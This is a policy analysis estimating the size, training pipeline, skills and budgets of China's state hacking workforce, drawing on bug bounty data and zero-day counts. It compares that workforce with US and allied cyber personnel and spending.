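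The size of the campus is no better as a measure. CyberScoop reported that only a quarter of the site was for the school, laboratories and computing facilities. The rest offered tax incentives to businesses that moved in. An estimate based on floor space, like Mandiant's for Unit 61398, would include those businesses' staff.

CSET expected the centre to provide talent that the hacking teams of the MSS, the MPS and the PLA lacked, but it did not estimate how many graduates would join them.

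### Competitions and practice ranges

In most Chinese hacking competitions, teams solve security puzzles or attack and defend a practice network. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) tracked 54 competitions that recur every year. The ten largest attract over 11,000 participants on average, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council report. If that average is per competition, the ten together receive about 110,000 entries a year.

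Competition entries overstate the number of skilled Chinese competitors, because keen students enter several competitions, not all entrants are skilled, and some events have had contestants from Vietnam, Japan, Russia and the United States. Far fewer people do well. Guangdong's Bay Area Cup drew over 10,000 registrations in 2025, and 450 people competed in the 2026 final, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *From Practical Drills to Jobs* (2026). In the six editions of another Guangdong contest, the Yangcheng Cup, 211 of more than 6,300 teams won prizes, or about 3 percent.

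The white paper, which covers 85,761 records from 420 events over three years, has the best public data on what contestants can do. Of the contestants with practical skills, 29 percent were strongest in web security and 22 percent in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Only 10 percent specialised in finding and exploiting flaws in compiled software, the skill most useful for making zero-day exploits. Seven in ten had a single speciality.

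Hacking competitions lead to state work. DeSombre Bernsen links the Qiangwang Cup to the PLA and RealWorldCTF to the MSS, and reports that the government and its main contractors try to recruit from such events. But banks and telecoms companies also use competitions to test their staff, and one national contest is for police academy students.

Practice ranges are closed networks where teams can test tools and rehearse attacks. CSET's *International CyberAI Progress* reports that China is building them rapidly. The number of ranges would not show how many people use them, because one range could serve a few dozen people or several thousand.

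In September 2026, nine organisations in Guangdong, including the MSS's software evaluation centre, agreed to train people together using cyber ranges and courses run by an institute under the industry ministry. The stated aim was to supply the region's security industry with workers, but the agreement could also help the MSS spot promising students early.

### The forecast of 3.27 million

Chinese officials and state media often cite a shortage of 3.27 million cybersecurity workers by 2027. CGTN's *China's demand for cybersecurity talents to reach 3.27 million by 2027* (2022) described them as "unfilled positions". The white paper's preface also presents 3.27 million as the gap, but its first chapter presents it as the number of practitioners China will need.

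The second version fits the white paper's other figures better. The white paper put the 2019 gap at between 700,000 and 1.4 million and the existing workforce at about 100,000. The higher gap plus the workforce is 1.5 million, close to its figure of 1.55 million practitioners needed in 2020. So 3.27 million is probably the total workforce required, and the shortage would be that number minus the people already employed.

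The 2027 forecast estimates demand for cybersecurity workers, not how many people can hack. If China had 100,000 practitioners in 2019 and added 30,000 graduates in each of the next eight years, it would have 340,000 in 2027 even if nobody left, about a tenth of the forecast. Employers are unlikely to leave nine-tenths of these jobs empty. According to the white paper, other IT staff at most employers do security work alongside their main duties. Much of the gap therefore consists of specialist posts that planners think should exist.

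The shortage also seems to be mainly one of skill. In 2021 the industry ministry found a ready supply of workers for routine maintenance and support but too few experts, according to the South China Morning Post's *China faces cybersecurity talent shortage*. In April 2026, a Guangdong job fair for internet and IT staff drew 15,000 job-seekers for about 3,800 posts. According to the preface to the 2026 report, the problem is no longer only one of numbers, since security staff must also learn to work with AI and defend it. Tan (2026) adds in *Report on the Practical Skills of Cybersecurity Talent Released*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, that few organisations have full-time AI security staff.

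Some of the organizations that describe the shortage have a stake in it. Integrity Technologies, which helped write the white paper and the 2026 report, promotes its own system for assessing security skills. A larger gap also helps universities and ministries argue for more funding.

### Who else wants the graduates

Most demand for security staff comes from organisations that need to defend their networks. In the white paper's breakdown by industry, energy accounted for 21 percent of demand, communications 16 percent and finance 9 percent. "Political and legal affairs", a Party term that covers the police, courts, prosecutors and state security, accounted for 14 percent, government departments 7 percent and national defence 1 percent.

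The last three add up to 22 percent, but this is a poor estimate of the share who become state hackers. It includes people who protect court records, examine suspects' phones or investigate online fraud. It also probably understates the military's needs, because the PLA has little reason to answer a survey about its vacancies and can recruit from its own university.

Private companies compete for the same people. The white paper found that job-seekers in cybersecurity expected about 14,000 yuan a month, while employers offered about 11,600. Most of i-Soon's technology staff earned 10,000 to 16,000 yuan a month in 2022, which was close to the going rate but much less than the best graduates could get. At a September 2026 fair in Guangdong, some posts paid 300,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, or 25,000 to 58,000 a month, though the fair also covered AI and chip design. Even 25,000 a month is more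 than i-Soon's best-paid technology staff received.

Researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that the government underpays the hackers it hires, but gives them considerable freedom and keeps its most sensitive work in-house. The PLA also puts some hackers off with fitness tests and other requirements that the MSS can avoid. CSET concluded that the national talent shortage makes it harder for the PLA to recruit qualified operators.

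Graduates who join private companies may still work for the state, however. DeSombre Bernsen reports that large security companies such as QiAnXin and Qihoo 360 provide services to the military and pass work to smaller firms. An engineer who joined for the salary may spend part of the year on a state contract. The share of graduates who hack for the state is therefore hard to define as well as to measure.

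### From graduates to state hackers

A simple chain connects the training figures to a number of hackers:

state hackers = graduates a year × share with offensive skills × share of those hired to hack for the state × years they stay

The third term includes contractors' staff as well as the employees of state bodies. Only the first term has an official figure behind it.

| Rate | Low case | High case | High case ÷ low case | Basis |
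|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates a year | 30,000 | 80,000 | 2.7 | Low: official figure. High: assumes 100 graduates at each of 792 institutions |
| Share with offensive skills | 5 percent | 30 percent | 6 | Assumed |
| Share of those hired to hack for the state | 10 percent | 40 percent | 4 | Assumed |
| Years they stay | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | Assumed |
| **State hackers at any one time** | **450** | **96,000** | **213** | |

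The white paper offers some guidance on how many graduates have offensive skills. The low case assumes 5 percent, half the share of skilled contestants who specialised in exploiting compiled software, since the average graduate is presumably weaker than the average skilled contestant. The high case assumes that roughly the same share of graduates have offensive skills as the share of skilled contestants who were strongest in web security, which is generous. There is no comparable evidence for the hiring share or the length of service.

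The share with offensive skills has the largest effect on the estimate. Raising it alone to its high value would lift the low case from 450 to 2,700, while raising only the number of graduates would lift the low case to 1,200. The figure that officials and journalists quote most often, 30,000 graduates, therefore has the least effect. Testing a random sample of graduates would narrow the estimate more than a new count of degrees.

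The low and high cases are both unconvincing. In the low case, i-Soon's estimated 30 to 45 operators would make up 7 to 10 percent of all the state's technical hackers, which is hard to reconcile with the dozens of groups that security companies track. At least one rate in the low case must be too low, or many hackers must not have cybersecurity degrees. Some certainly don't, since Unit 61398 recruited from computer science and circuits courses and, according to the white paper, many capable people are self-taught.

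The high case assumes that universities have produced 80,000 cybersecurity graduates a year for a decade and that the state and its contractors hire 12 percent of them, or 9,600 new hackers a year. Many of the courses are less than a decade old, so earlier classes must have been smaller, and the high case's total of 96,000 is too high even if every other rate is right.

The calculation is more useful run backwards, as a check on other estimates. The narrow reading of Wray's ratio implied about 50,000 hackers. If they stayed ten years on average, the state would need 5,000 recruits a year, a sixth of 30,000 annual graduates or a sixteenth of 80,000. China could probably find that many, particularly if the 50,000 include managers and linguists with other degrees. The training figures are compatible with the FBI's estimate, but they would be equally compatible with a force of 10,000.

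### "Into the hundreds of thousands"

In May 2026 Nikita Shah, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a much larger claim. Her commentary, *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, describes hacking competitions, universities, ranges, cyber militias and research institutes as a "direct talent pipeline" into state institutions including the MSS and the PLA, at a scale "that reaches into the hundreds of thousands". It does not break the number down or specify which people it covers.

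The claim could refer to the number of people in training. If students take four years to graduate, 30,000 graduates a year imply about 120,000 students enrolled at any time, and 80,000 imply 320,000. Contestants, militia members and institute staff would add fewer than their full numbers because the groups overlap. The white paper found that 95 percent of contestants aged 18 to 25 were students, and the same student could enter competitions, practise on a range and belong to a university militia unit. That reading would make the claim reasonable, but most of these people will never work for the MSS or the PLA.

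It is very unlikely that hundreds of thousands of people go into those two organisations, though the wording also allows that reading. A force of 200,000 whose members stayed ten years would need 20,000 recruits a year, twice as many as in the high case above. That is two-thirds of the white paper's figure for annual graduates, or a quarter of 80,000, and banks, telecoms companies and contractors would have to hire from the remainder. If members stayed only five years, the force would need 40,000 recruits a year, which exceeds the white paper's figure.

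The total is also several times larger than the 60,000 cyber personnel that the Commission reported for the PLA. Elsewhere in the commentary, Shah refers to "thousands of actors" using China's covert methods. "Actors" could mean people or groups, but the phrase suggests she was not thinking of a standing force of hundreds of thousands of hackers.

### China's pipeline and America's

DeSombre Bernsen concluded in 2025 that China's domestic pipeline "dwarfs" the American one. In 2022, testifying to the Commission as Winnona DeSombre, she had said that both countries were short of cyber staff. The two statements are compatible because China can train more people than the United States and still have jobs to fill.

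Her testimony put China's deficit at 1.4 million jobs, about four times America's 300,000 to 400,000. But 1.4 million is the top of the white paper's range for 2019, and the bottom, 700,000, is only about twice America's deficit. She still expected China to cope better, because its operations were already effective despite the shortage and it could draw on companies and universities, while poor pay, slow security clearances and visa problems discouraged engineers from working for the American government.

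The evidence for "dwarfs" is mainly about participation. She compared the average turnout at China's ten largest competitions, over 11,000 people, with the 2,000 who enter the US Cyber Open, the main government-sponsored contest in the United States. The ratio is more than five to one, but China has about four times as many people, so the gap per person is modest. In her own data from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, the United States has more registered teams than any other country. The site is used mostly in the West, so it probably misses many Chinese teams, but counting only government-sponsored contests also misses many American competitors.

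Counting designated schools gives a different impression. The white paper noted that 334 American institutions held a government cybersecurity certification by September 2020, compared with China's 11 leading schools. The American certification is much easier to obtain, and most of those institutions teach defence. CSET's *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline* made a closer comparison between the 11 Chinese schools and the 20 American universities certified in cyber operations. Eight of the 11 included AI or machine learning in their cybersecurity degrees, while only one of the 20 offered even an optional class. China may therefore have had a lead in combining the two subjects, although this evidence dates from 2021.

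The comparison also leaves out talent that the United States recruits from abroad. DeSombre Bernsen found that American companies that look for software flaws hire researchers from allied countries, Europe and South America, while China relies largely on its own graduates. Comparing only domestic pipelines therefore overstates China's advantage in the talent its government can use. China may be narrowing the gap in foreign recruitment, since she reports that it is increasingly recruiting in East Asia and the Middle East.

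## A small elite and a large workforce

A count of China's hackers is most useful if the state's results depend on how many people it employs, but a few exceptional people may matter more for finding software flaws. *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024) quotes Wray's 50-to-1 ratio and argues that it obscures China's reliance on a small pool of elite researchers. Its evidence comes from Benincasa's own study at ETH Zurich of who reports flaws to Apple, Google and Microsoft.

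### Who reports the flaws

All three companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They also publish credits for most reports, so researchers can count them. For *From Vegas to Chengdu*, Benincasa (2024) downloaded Microsoft's records, compiled those for Google's Android system by hand, and took Apple's from an Atlantic Council database that ends in January 2022. He removed duplicates and marked each report from 2017 to 2023 as Chinese or not, often by looking up the reporter's employer. He counted uncertain cases as non-Chinese, so his Chinese totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

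Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of the reports, researchers elsewhere 59 percent, and anonymous reporters the remaining 14 percent. Even if every anonymous reporter was Chinese, China's share would be 41 percent. The table gives the share for each programme, calculated from Benincasa's counts. (For Android he prints 56 and 35 percent, which don't match them.)

| Programme and period | Chinese reports | Share of all reports | Largest Chinese contributor's part of the Chinese total |
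|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2017–20 | 916 | 49 percent | Qihoo 360, almost 70 percent |
| Android, 2021–23 | 680 | 37 percent | OPPO, over 40 percent |
| Microsoft, 2017–20 | 863 | 27 percent | Qihoo 360, almost 60 percent |
| Microsoft, 2021–23 | 783 | 18 percent | Cyber Kunlun, 41 percent |
| Apple, 2017–20 | 307 | 15 percent | Qihoo 360, 31 percent |
| Apple, 2021–January 2022 | 142 | 28 percent | Ant Group, 46 percent |

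Inside these companies, a few individuals did much of the reporting. Yuki Chen made 197 of Cyber Kunlun's 319 reports to Microsoft between 2021 and 2023, or 62 percent. His reports were a quarter of all those Microsoft received from China. In the previous four years, when he worked for Qihoo 360, he also made a quarter of China's reports, 215 of 863. At Sangfor, another security company, Peng Zhiniang contributed to 69 of 74 reports. Apple's records do not name individuals, so the same pattern cannot be checked there.

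Chen's team at Qihoo, 360 Vulcan, may have had more than 40 members. His colleagues made 99 reports to Microsoft in four years. If there were 40 of them, they averaged about 2.5 each, and Chen made more than 80 times as many as his average colleague. The gap in ability was probably smaller, because some colleagues presumably worked on other products and a credit may go to the person who filed the report rather than to everyone who helped. Even so, the team's headcount would have been a very poor guide to its output.

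### What happened when Chen changed employer

In 2020 Chen left Qihoo with other members of Vulcan to set up Cyber Kunlun. Qihoo's reports to Microsoft dropped sharply, and the new company soon became the largest Chinese contributor. Reports to Android changed in a similar way. Han Zinuo had made over half of the reports from one of Qihoo's teams, and after he moved to the phone maker OPPO, it submitted about 300, most of them his.

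It is hard to tell from these moves how much one person matters. The United States imposed sanctions on Qihoo in May 2020, which probably discouraged its remaining staff from dealing with American companies. Tencent, which was not under the same sanctions, also cut its reporting to all three programmes at about that time. Qihoo also lost several skilled people at once, including Chen.

China's total output barely suffered. Its researchers sent Android about 19 reports a month both before and after 2020, and their reports to Microsoft rose from 18 a month to 22. Excluding Chen's reports, the Microsoft figure rose from 13.5 a month to about 16. A star's departure can ruin a team, but the country keeps his output if he moves to another Chinese company. It would lose that output if he emigrated or retired, but the study includes no such case.

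An exceptional researcher can also make other people more productive. A later ETH study covered 40 influential figures from China's early "red hacker" groups. According to an account published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, many red hackers went on to found security companies or build security teams at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Part of today's workforce therefore owes its jobs, and probably some of its training, to a small number of people.

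Benincasa's study does not establish that talent is more concentrated in China than elsewhere, because it groups all other countries together. A few people may well dominate American or Israeli reporting too. Chen was exceptional by any country's standards, though, since Microsoft named him its top outside researcher in 2019 and in each year from 2021 to 2023.

### A reported flaw is not an intrusion

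Bug bounty reports are an indirect measure of hacking capability. When a researcher reports a flaw, the company fixes it, and attackers can use it only against people who haven't installed the update. Unreported flaws are the most useful for espionage, and a researcher who worked secretly for the MSS or the PLA might never appear in the records.

Finding a flaw is also much easier than turning it into a dependable tool. Chen's 197 reports in three years average more than one a week, but people in the industry told DeSombre Bernsen that creating a zero-day exploit for a widely used product can take six to 18 months of full-time work. The developer has to establish that the flaw is exploitable, that the attack won't alert the victim and that it works on several versions of the product. Attacking a modern system often requires several exploits used together. The number of flaws a person reports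 is therefore weak evidence of whether they could build such exploits, though a team with many flaws to choose from has an advantage.

The people in the study are mostly civilians, and Benincasa found no clear evidence directly tying most of them to state operations. In his account, they find the flaws, while contract hackers carry out the intrusions. Since September 2021, organisations doing business in China have had to report any zero-days they find to the authorities within 48 hours. Companies can also voluntarily submit flaws to a database run by the MSS. Its top tier, which must submit the most, has 29 firms, including Qihoo 360, Cyber Kunlun and Sangfor.

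One case shows how much a single researcher can contribute. At the 2018 Tianfu Cup, Zhao Qixun demonstrated an iPhone exploit called Chaos. Hackers began using it against Uyghurs soon afterwards and continued until Apple released a fix in January 2019. Western journalists linked the campaign to the Chinese government. If they were right, the state obtained an expensive surveillance tool without employing the man who made it, and he would not appear in any count of its staff.

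### Zero-days attributed to Chinese groups

Counts of the zero-days that hackers have used are a closer measure of state capability. The most recent annual count is *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group. It counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and attributed at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups, more than to any other state's hackers.

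| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero-days Google tracked | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Attributed to Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |

Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* breaks down 42 of the 2025 cases. Google firmly attributed 12 to states, seven of them to China. It attributed none to North Korean hackers, down from five in 2024. Commercial spyware companies accounted for 15.

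Those 15 make the ranking of countries less reliable. When a government buys exploits from a spyware company, Google's figures usually list them under the company, whereas a Chinese contractor's work for the MSS presumably counts as Chinese. The breakdown also leaves 48 zero-days unattributed. If Chinese groups used the same share of those as of the other 42, their total would be about 21.

Google counts only detected and disclosed zero-days. Charrier and colleagues think their count for firewalls, routers and similar devices, which Chinese groups favour, is probably too low. As with the intrusion counts, the fall from 12 to five and the rise back to 10 are weak evidence of changes in staffing.

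The count does show how few specialists this work might need. At six to 18 months each, 10 exploits would take one researcher five to 15 years. If Google saw only one Chinese zero-day in ten, the true number would be 100, or a year's work for 50 to 150 people. Failed attempts would raise the total, but simple flaws would take less time, and Charrier and colleagues found that many flaws in business equipment allowed fairly basic attacks. Even 500 people would be 1 percent of the 50,000 hackers that the narrow reading of Wray's ratio implies.

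It would be hard to expand this group quickly. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, but that only the low hundreds could learn to do it well. If there are 100 to 300 such people, and China's share of them matches its 27 percent share of the bug bounty reports, it would have about 30 to 80. This estimate is very rough. The scarcity may also ease, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was already changing the pace of discovery.

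### Why China still needs the large workforce

Operators, linguists and analysts still have to work on each victim after an exploit succeeds, and a good exploit gives them more to do. In September 2026 the security company Proofpoint found at least four espionage groups, most of them linked to Chinese state intelligence, using the same kit to attack Google's Chrome browser (Martin, 2026, *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*). The victims included American defence contractors and government agencies in Southeast Asia. The code was almost identical, down to the variable names, but each group had its own targets, malware and servers.

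Later that month another security company, Volexity, found a group it calls UTA0565 using the same kit (Kapko, 2026, *Volexity spots another China-aligned threat group exploiting Chrome and Microsoft defects*). UTA0565 may be an additional group or one that Proofpoint tracks under a different name. Either way, one small team of developers could have supplied all of these groups, but each group needed its own operators. Nobody has established whether the kit came from the government, a shared contractor or a seller on the open market.

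Attackers often don't need a zero-day. They can use flaws that the maker has already published and fixed, because many organisations are slow to install updates. DeSombre Bernsen reports that China gets more use out of its exploits by putting additional resources into them and by continuing to use them after a fix is available. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reports that attackers hit 88 percent of the vulnerabilities exploited in the first half of 2026 within 48 hours of disclosure. Chinese groups began using React2Shell, a critical flaw in popular web-development software, in less than a day.

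A large staff is an advantage when the deadline is 48 hours. A zero-day researcher can spend a year on one problem, but a state that wants to exploit five newly published flaws in the same week needs five teams. Those teams only have to be competent, because each published fix shows them roughly where the flaw is.

Benincasa asks why Chinese hackers remain so effective when Chinese researchers report so many flaws to Western companies. He suggests that the hackers may have other zero-days, that organisations may be slow to install fixes, or that victims may have poor security. Slow updates and weak security would favour a country with many moderately skilled hackers. If unreported zero-days are the main reason, the elite matters more. The evidence does not settle the question, but the speed of attacks on published flaws suggests that victims' slow updates and weak security explain much of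 the hackers' success.

Even research on flaws can require many people when the aim is a working product. The online retailer Pinduoduo assembled about 100 engineers and product managers to find flaws in Android phones and exploit them to spy on customers and competitors. This was a company project, not a state one, and Pinduoduo had reportedly dismissed its head of cybersecurity, the well-known hacker He Qidan, for refusing to carry out attacks. Losing its best researcher may have increased the number of people the team needed, but keeping the spying tools working on many phone models also took ordinary engineering work.

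### What more staff would add

A campaign with invented figures can illustrate the effect of staff numbers. Suppose one researcher spends a year on an exploit, and each victim then takes half a month of an operator's time and a month of work by linguists and analysts. Server costs rise more slowly because the same servers can be used for many victims.

| Person-months of work | 100 victims | 1,000 victims |
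|---|---|---|
| Building the exploit | 12 | 12 |
| Running servers | 10 | 30 |
| Working inside victims' networks | 50 | 500 |
| Translating and analysing stolen files | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **172** | **1,542** |

Hacking ten times as many victims takes nine times as much work but no more research, so the exploit's share of the total work falls from 7 percent to less than 1 percent. A larger campaign is more likely to attract attention, though, and the hackers may need a new exploit once the maker fixes the flaw. Even three exploits would account for only about 2 percent of the work on 1,000 victims.

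The amount of translation, tailored phishing and work inside networks that a state can do grows almost in proportion to its staff. So does the amount of stolen email it can analyse, but staff numbers matter much less for data that a computer can search, such as the call logs i-Soon took from a South Korean telecoms operator. Infrastructure and shared tools need only a few more people as the number of users rises. More staff also help a state exploit more published flaws at once, but make little difference to scanning for vulnerable machines, which software such as QScan does automatically.

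Ordinary recruits help least with research on the best-protected phones and browsers. Hacking contests offer some evidence of how few people can do this work. After China stopped its researchers from competing abroad in 2018, the international contest Pwn2Own lost the teams that had specialised in phones, and in 2022 and 2023 nobody there tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel. Benincasa thinks the absence of the Chinese teams is the best explanation, though private buyers may also have offered more than the prizes were worth.

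A country that trains more students and contestants has a better chance of finding another elite researcher like Yuki Chen, but that argument doesn't apply to the number of people the state employs. If China doubled a force of 50,000 by hiring average graduates, it could perhaps watch twice as many victims but might not produce any more iPhone exploits.

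## Staff and budgets compared with the United States and its allies

The best-known comparison of Chinese and American cyber forces is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's ratio of ten to one, which compares up to 60,000 PLA personnel with the roughly 6,000 people in U.S. Cyber Command's Cyber Mission Force. But many more Americans do cyber work for the government, and enough is public about them to recalculate the ratio. Depending on which Americans one counts, the same 60,000 Chinese personnel outnumber them by 30 to one or are the smaller group.

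### Whom the American figures cover

| American group | People | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber National Mission Force | 2,000 | Military, civilian and contractor staff in 39 teams |
| Cyber Mission Force, 2018 | 6,200 | 133 teams for attack, defence and support |
| Units aligned with Cyber Command, end of 2024 | 20,827 | Everyone assigned to 81 organisations, including 6,285 contractors |
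| All Defense Department cyber units, end of 2024 | 70,264 | Everyone assigned to 434 organisations, including 9,501 contractors |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 2024 | 39,000 | All civilian and military staff, whatever their job |

Most people in each of the first three rows are also counted in the row below, so the rows can't be added together. The smallest figure comes from DVIDS, the U.S. military's news service, and covers the part of the Cyber Mission Force that defends the country against foreign hackers.

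The figure for the whole Cyber Mission Force, from the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), dates from 2018. In 2022 the force received authority for up to 14 more teams, which would bring the total to 147. At the 2018 average of 47 people per team, the force would then have about 6,900 people, and the Commission's ratio would fall from ten to one to about nine to one.

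The Commission called the members of this force "cyber operators", but many do other work. Protection teams defend the Defense Department's own networks, and support teams provide analysis and planning. National mission teams watch foreign hackers and block their attacks. Combat mission teams, which conduct operations for the military's regional and other joint commands, come closest to an attack force.

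The two larger Defense Department figures come from *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The department had no ready way to list its own cyber units. GAO sent questionnaires to 134 organisations, then identified 360 more and collected their figures separately. The audit took almost two years, even with the department's cooperation.

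GAO counted everyone assigned to a cyber unit, regardless of role, and left out people who do cyber work in other kinds of unit. The total excludes more than 3,000 Navy posts for sailors who run networks aboard ships. Numbers for special operations units are classified. A third of the 60,763 military and civilian personnel in the count (20,046) are in Air Force communications squadrons, which keep the department's networks running.

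The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign networks, classifies the size of its workforce. The figure of 39,000 comes from a fact sheet hosted by the State of Maryland, where the agency has its headquarters. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* allows a rough check. Its sources said the agency had to cut 8 percent of its civilians, or 1,500 to 2,000 people, which implies 19,000 to 25,000 civilians. If the total is 39,000, the other 14,000 to 20,000 would be military, a high but believable share for an agency that supports combat operations.

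### How the choice of Americans changes the ratio

The next table compares each group with the same 60,000 PLA personnel. The last row adds only the NSA's civilians, assumed to number 22,000, because GAO may already have counted some of the troops who work at the agency.

| Americans in the comparison | Number | PLA personnel per American |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber National Mission Force | 2,000 | 30 |
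| Cyber Mission Force | 6,200 | 9.7 |
| Units aligned with Cyber Command, with contractors | 20,827 | 2.9 |
| All Defense Department cyber units, without contractors | 60,763 | 1.0 |
| All Defense Department cyber units, with contractors | 70,264 | 0.85 |
| The same, plus NSA civilians | about 92,000 | 0.65 |

The fourth row is probably the closest match, because both figures are broad counts of military and civilian staff. They are almost equal. But if the 60,000 excludes the PLA's network maintenance crews, the American figure should exclude the equivalent American crews. Removing the Air Force communications squadrons alone would leave about 40,700 Americans, or 1.5 Chinese staff for each American.

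The last row is skewed in the other direction, against China, because it adds an American intelligence agency but no Chinese one. Including the earlier estimate of 7,000 to 25,000 contractor staff doing state hacking would bring the Chinese total to between 67,000 and 85,000. The MSS and the police would then need another 7,000 to 25,000 people to match the American total of 92,000. They may well have that many, but there is no public count of either.

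Another comparison that includes signals intelligence on both sides uses the 130,000 people attributed in 2012 to the PLA's Third Department. That is 1.4 times the same 92,000 Americans. This is only a rough check, because the two figures are 12 years apart and the Third Department no longer exists, but the ratio is much closer to parity than to ten to one.

Comparing only the number of operators would be more useful, but neither country publishes that figure. The Commission cited one comparison of offensive forces, in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies classed 2.8 percent of the units under U.S. Cyber Command as offensive, against 18.2 percent in China's Strategic Support Force. If the 2.8 percent were a share of people, the Cyber Mission Force would have about 170 people on offence, the equivalent of fewer than four of its 133 teams, which is hard to believe when it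 has a whole category of combat teams. The institute defined offence as disrupting or destroying networks or data, which seems to leave out espionage.

Any estimate of operators therefore has to assume what share of each force they make up. If 5 to 20 percent of the 60,000 are operators, the PLA has 3,000 to 12,000. If a quarter to half of the US Cyber Mission Force are operators, it has about 1,550 to 3,100. The ratio of Chinese to American operators could then be between about one to one and almost eight to one. Including the NSA's operators would lower the ratio. Including those of the MSS and its contractors would raise it, probably by more, because the MSS does most of China's cyber-espionage.

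A ratio of total staff doesn't indicate how many people in the United States and China work against the other country, because both forces have other targets too. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) describes Cyber Command's work in Venezuela, Iran and the region around Ukraine, its work against drug cartels and ransomware gangs, and more than two dozen missions in 2025 to hunt for intruders on partners' networks. China's hackers also spend much of their time on Taiwan, South-East Asia and dissidents abroad.

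### Adding the allies

Cyber agencies in allied countries also combine several kinds of work. Australia's Signals Directorate and Canada's Communications Security Establishment each handle signals intelligence, cyber defence and offensive operations. Britain has a separate National Cyber Force for offensive operations, but it draws on GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, so adding their staff numbers together could count some people twice. Comparing the total staff of any of these agencies with the number of Chinese "hackers" would include linguists, mathematicians and people who advise companies on security in the allied figure.

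Including allied staff lowers the ratio of Chinese to American staff more when the American count is narrow. If the allies had 3,000 people in teams like those of the Cyber Mission Force, an invented figure, including them would lower the Commission's ratio from about ten to one to 6.5 to one. Adding the same 3,000 to the broadest American total would lower the ratio only from 0.65 to 0.63, and adding 20,000 would lower it only to 0.54.

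The broad totals also bear on Wray's claim that China has a bigger hacking programme than every other major nation combined. If he meant staff and included the United States, China would need more than 92,000 people to exceed the US total alone. If US allies have another 20,000 staff, the MSS and the police would have to supply between 27,000 and 45,000 people on top of the PLA and the contractors for the claim to hold. That is possible, but the claim is easier to defend if it refers only to operators or leaves out the people who maintain and protect networks.

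### Money and wages

American cyber budgets are public in outline, but the totals depend on what is counted. According to GAO, the Defense Department requested $14.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in fiscal year 2025. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2027 request for "cyberspace operations" at $7.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion is for Cyber Command. The larger figure also includes cybersecurity and research, so the difference between the two is not evidence that spending fell.

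Neither total can include all of the NSA's spending. The 2027 request leaves $3.6 billion for all other defence organisations combined, including the NSA. Assuming $150,000 a year in pay and benefits for each employee, 39,000 NSA staff would cost about $5.9 billion. Comparisons of published budgets therefore leave out much of the spending of the NSA, America's largest hacking agency.

China publishes no comparable figure, so any estimate has to start from headcount. If 60,000 people each earned i-Soon's typical wage of roughly $22,000 a year, their pay would total $1.3 billion. Multiplying the same headcount by i-Soon's annual revenue per employee, about $200,000, gives $12 billion. The first figure leaves out servers, software, buildings and pensions, while the second includes the company's profit and relies on a revenue claim that may be inflated. China's actual spending on its military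 cyber force could be almost anywhere between them.

Dividing the American cyber budget of $14.5 billion by GAO's count of 70,264 people gives $206,000 per person, which is coincidentally nearly the same as i-Soon's revenue per employee. But that budget also pays for research and equipment used outside the units GAO counted, and it may not include all of the troops' pay.

The comparison is clearer when it covers only wages and counts contractors on both sides. At $150,000 each, the 70,264 Americans would cost $10.5 billion a year. At i-Soon's rates, 67,000 to 85,000 Chinese workers would cost $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. The United States would therefore pay about six to seven times as much for a workforce of similar size, or about four to five times as much if each American cost only $100,000. Cyber Command's $4.1 billion request would pay about 190,000 people at i-Soon's wages.

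Because wages are lower in China, a comparison in dollars makes its effort look much smaller than it is. Low wages help most with work that takes many people, such as translating stolen files or working inside victims' networks. They have less effect on the price of exploits and computer hardware, which China may have to buy on international markets. No public evidence shows what the PLA's cyber staff earn, so the wage advantage may not apply to them at all.

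The two countries also use contractors differently. American contractors make up 14 percent of the people in GAO's count and 30 percent of those in units aligned with Cyber Command. Their cost is already part of the American budget, and many work alongside government staff. Chinese bureaus often buy a finished product instead, such as access to an inbox or a year's subscription to an email platform. American contractors are therefore relatively easy to include in a headcount, while the work of Chinese contractors is relatively easy to count as purchases.

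### American cuts since 2025

GAO's count is for the end of 2024, and American staffing has fallen since. Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) cites three unnamed sources who said the NSA had lost around 2,000 people that year through dismissals, departures and deferred resignations. If it hired nobody, the 39,000 would have fallen to about 37,000.

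The Defense Department cut its civilian workforce by about 10 percent in 2025, or more than 78,000 people, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). GAO found that the department did not consistently analyse the effects. It is unclear how many of those people worked in cyber units, but the cuts may have changed the cyber total very little. If a quarter of the 60,763 people in GAO's earlier cyber count were civilians and a tenth of them left, the loss would be about 1,500 people, or 2.5 percent.

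The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies and local governments defend themselves, has also lost staff and money. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* (Ferren) reports similar cuts to cyber defence offices across the government, without giving numbers. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi) argues that no strategy against Chinese hacking can work until the government restores this capacity. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and the tables above do not count its staff. Cutting the agency in half would therefore leave the ratios in those tables unchanged, even though companies such as water utilities might get less help during an attack.

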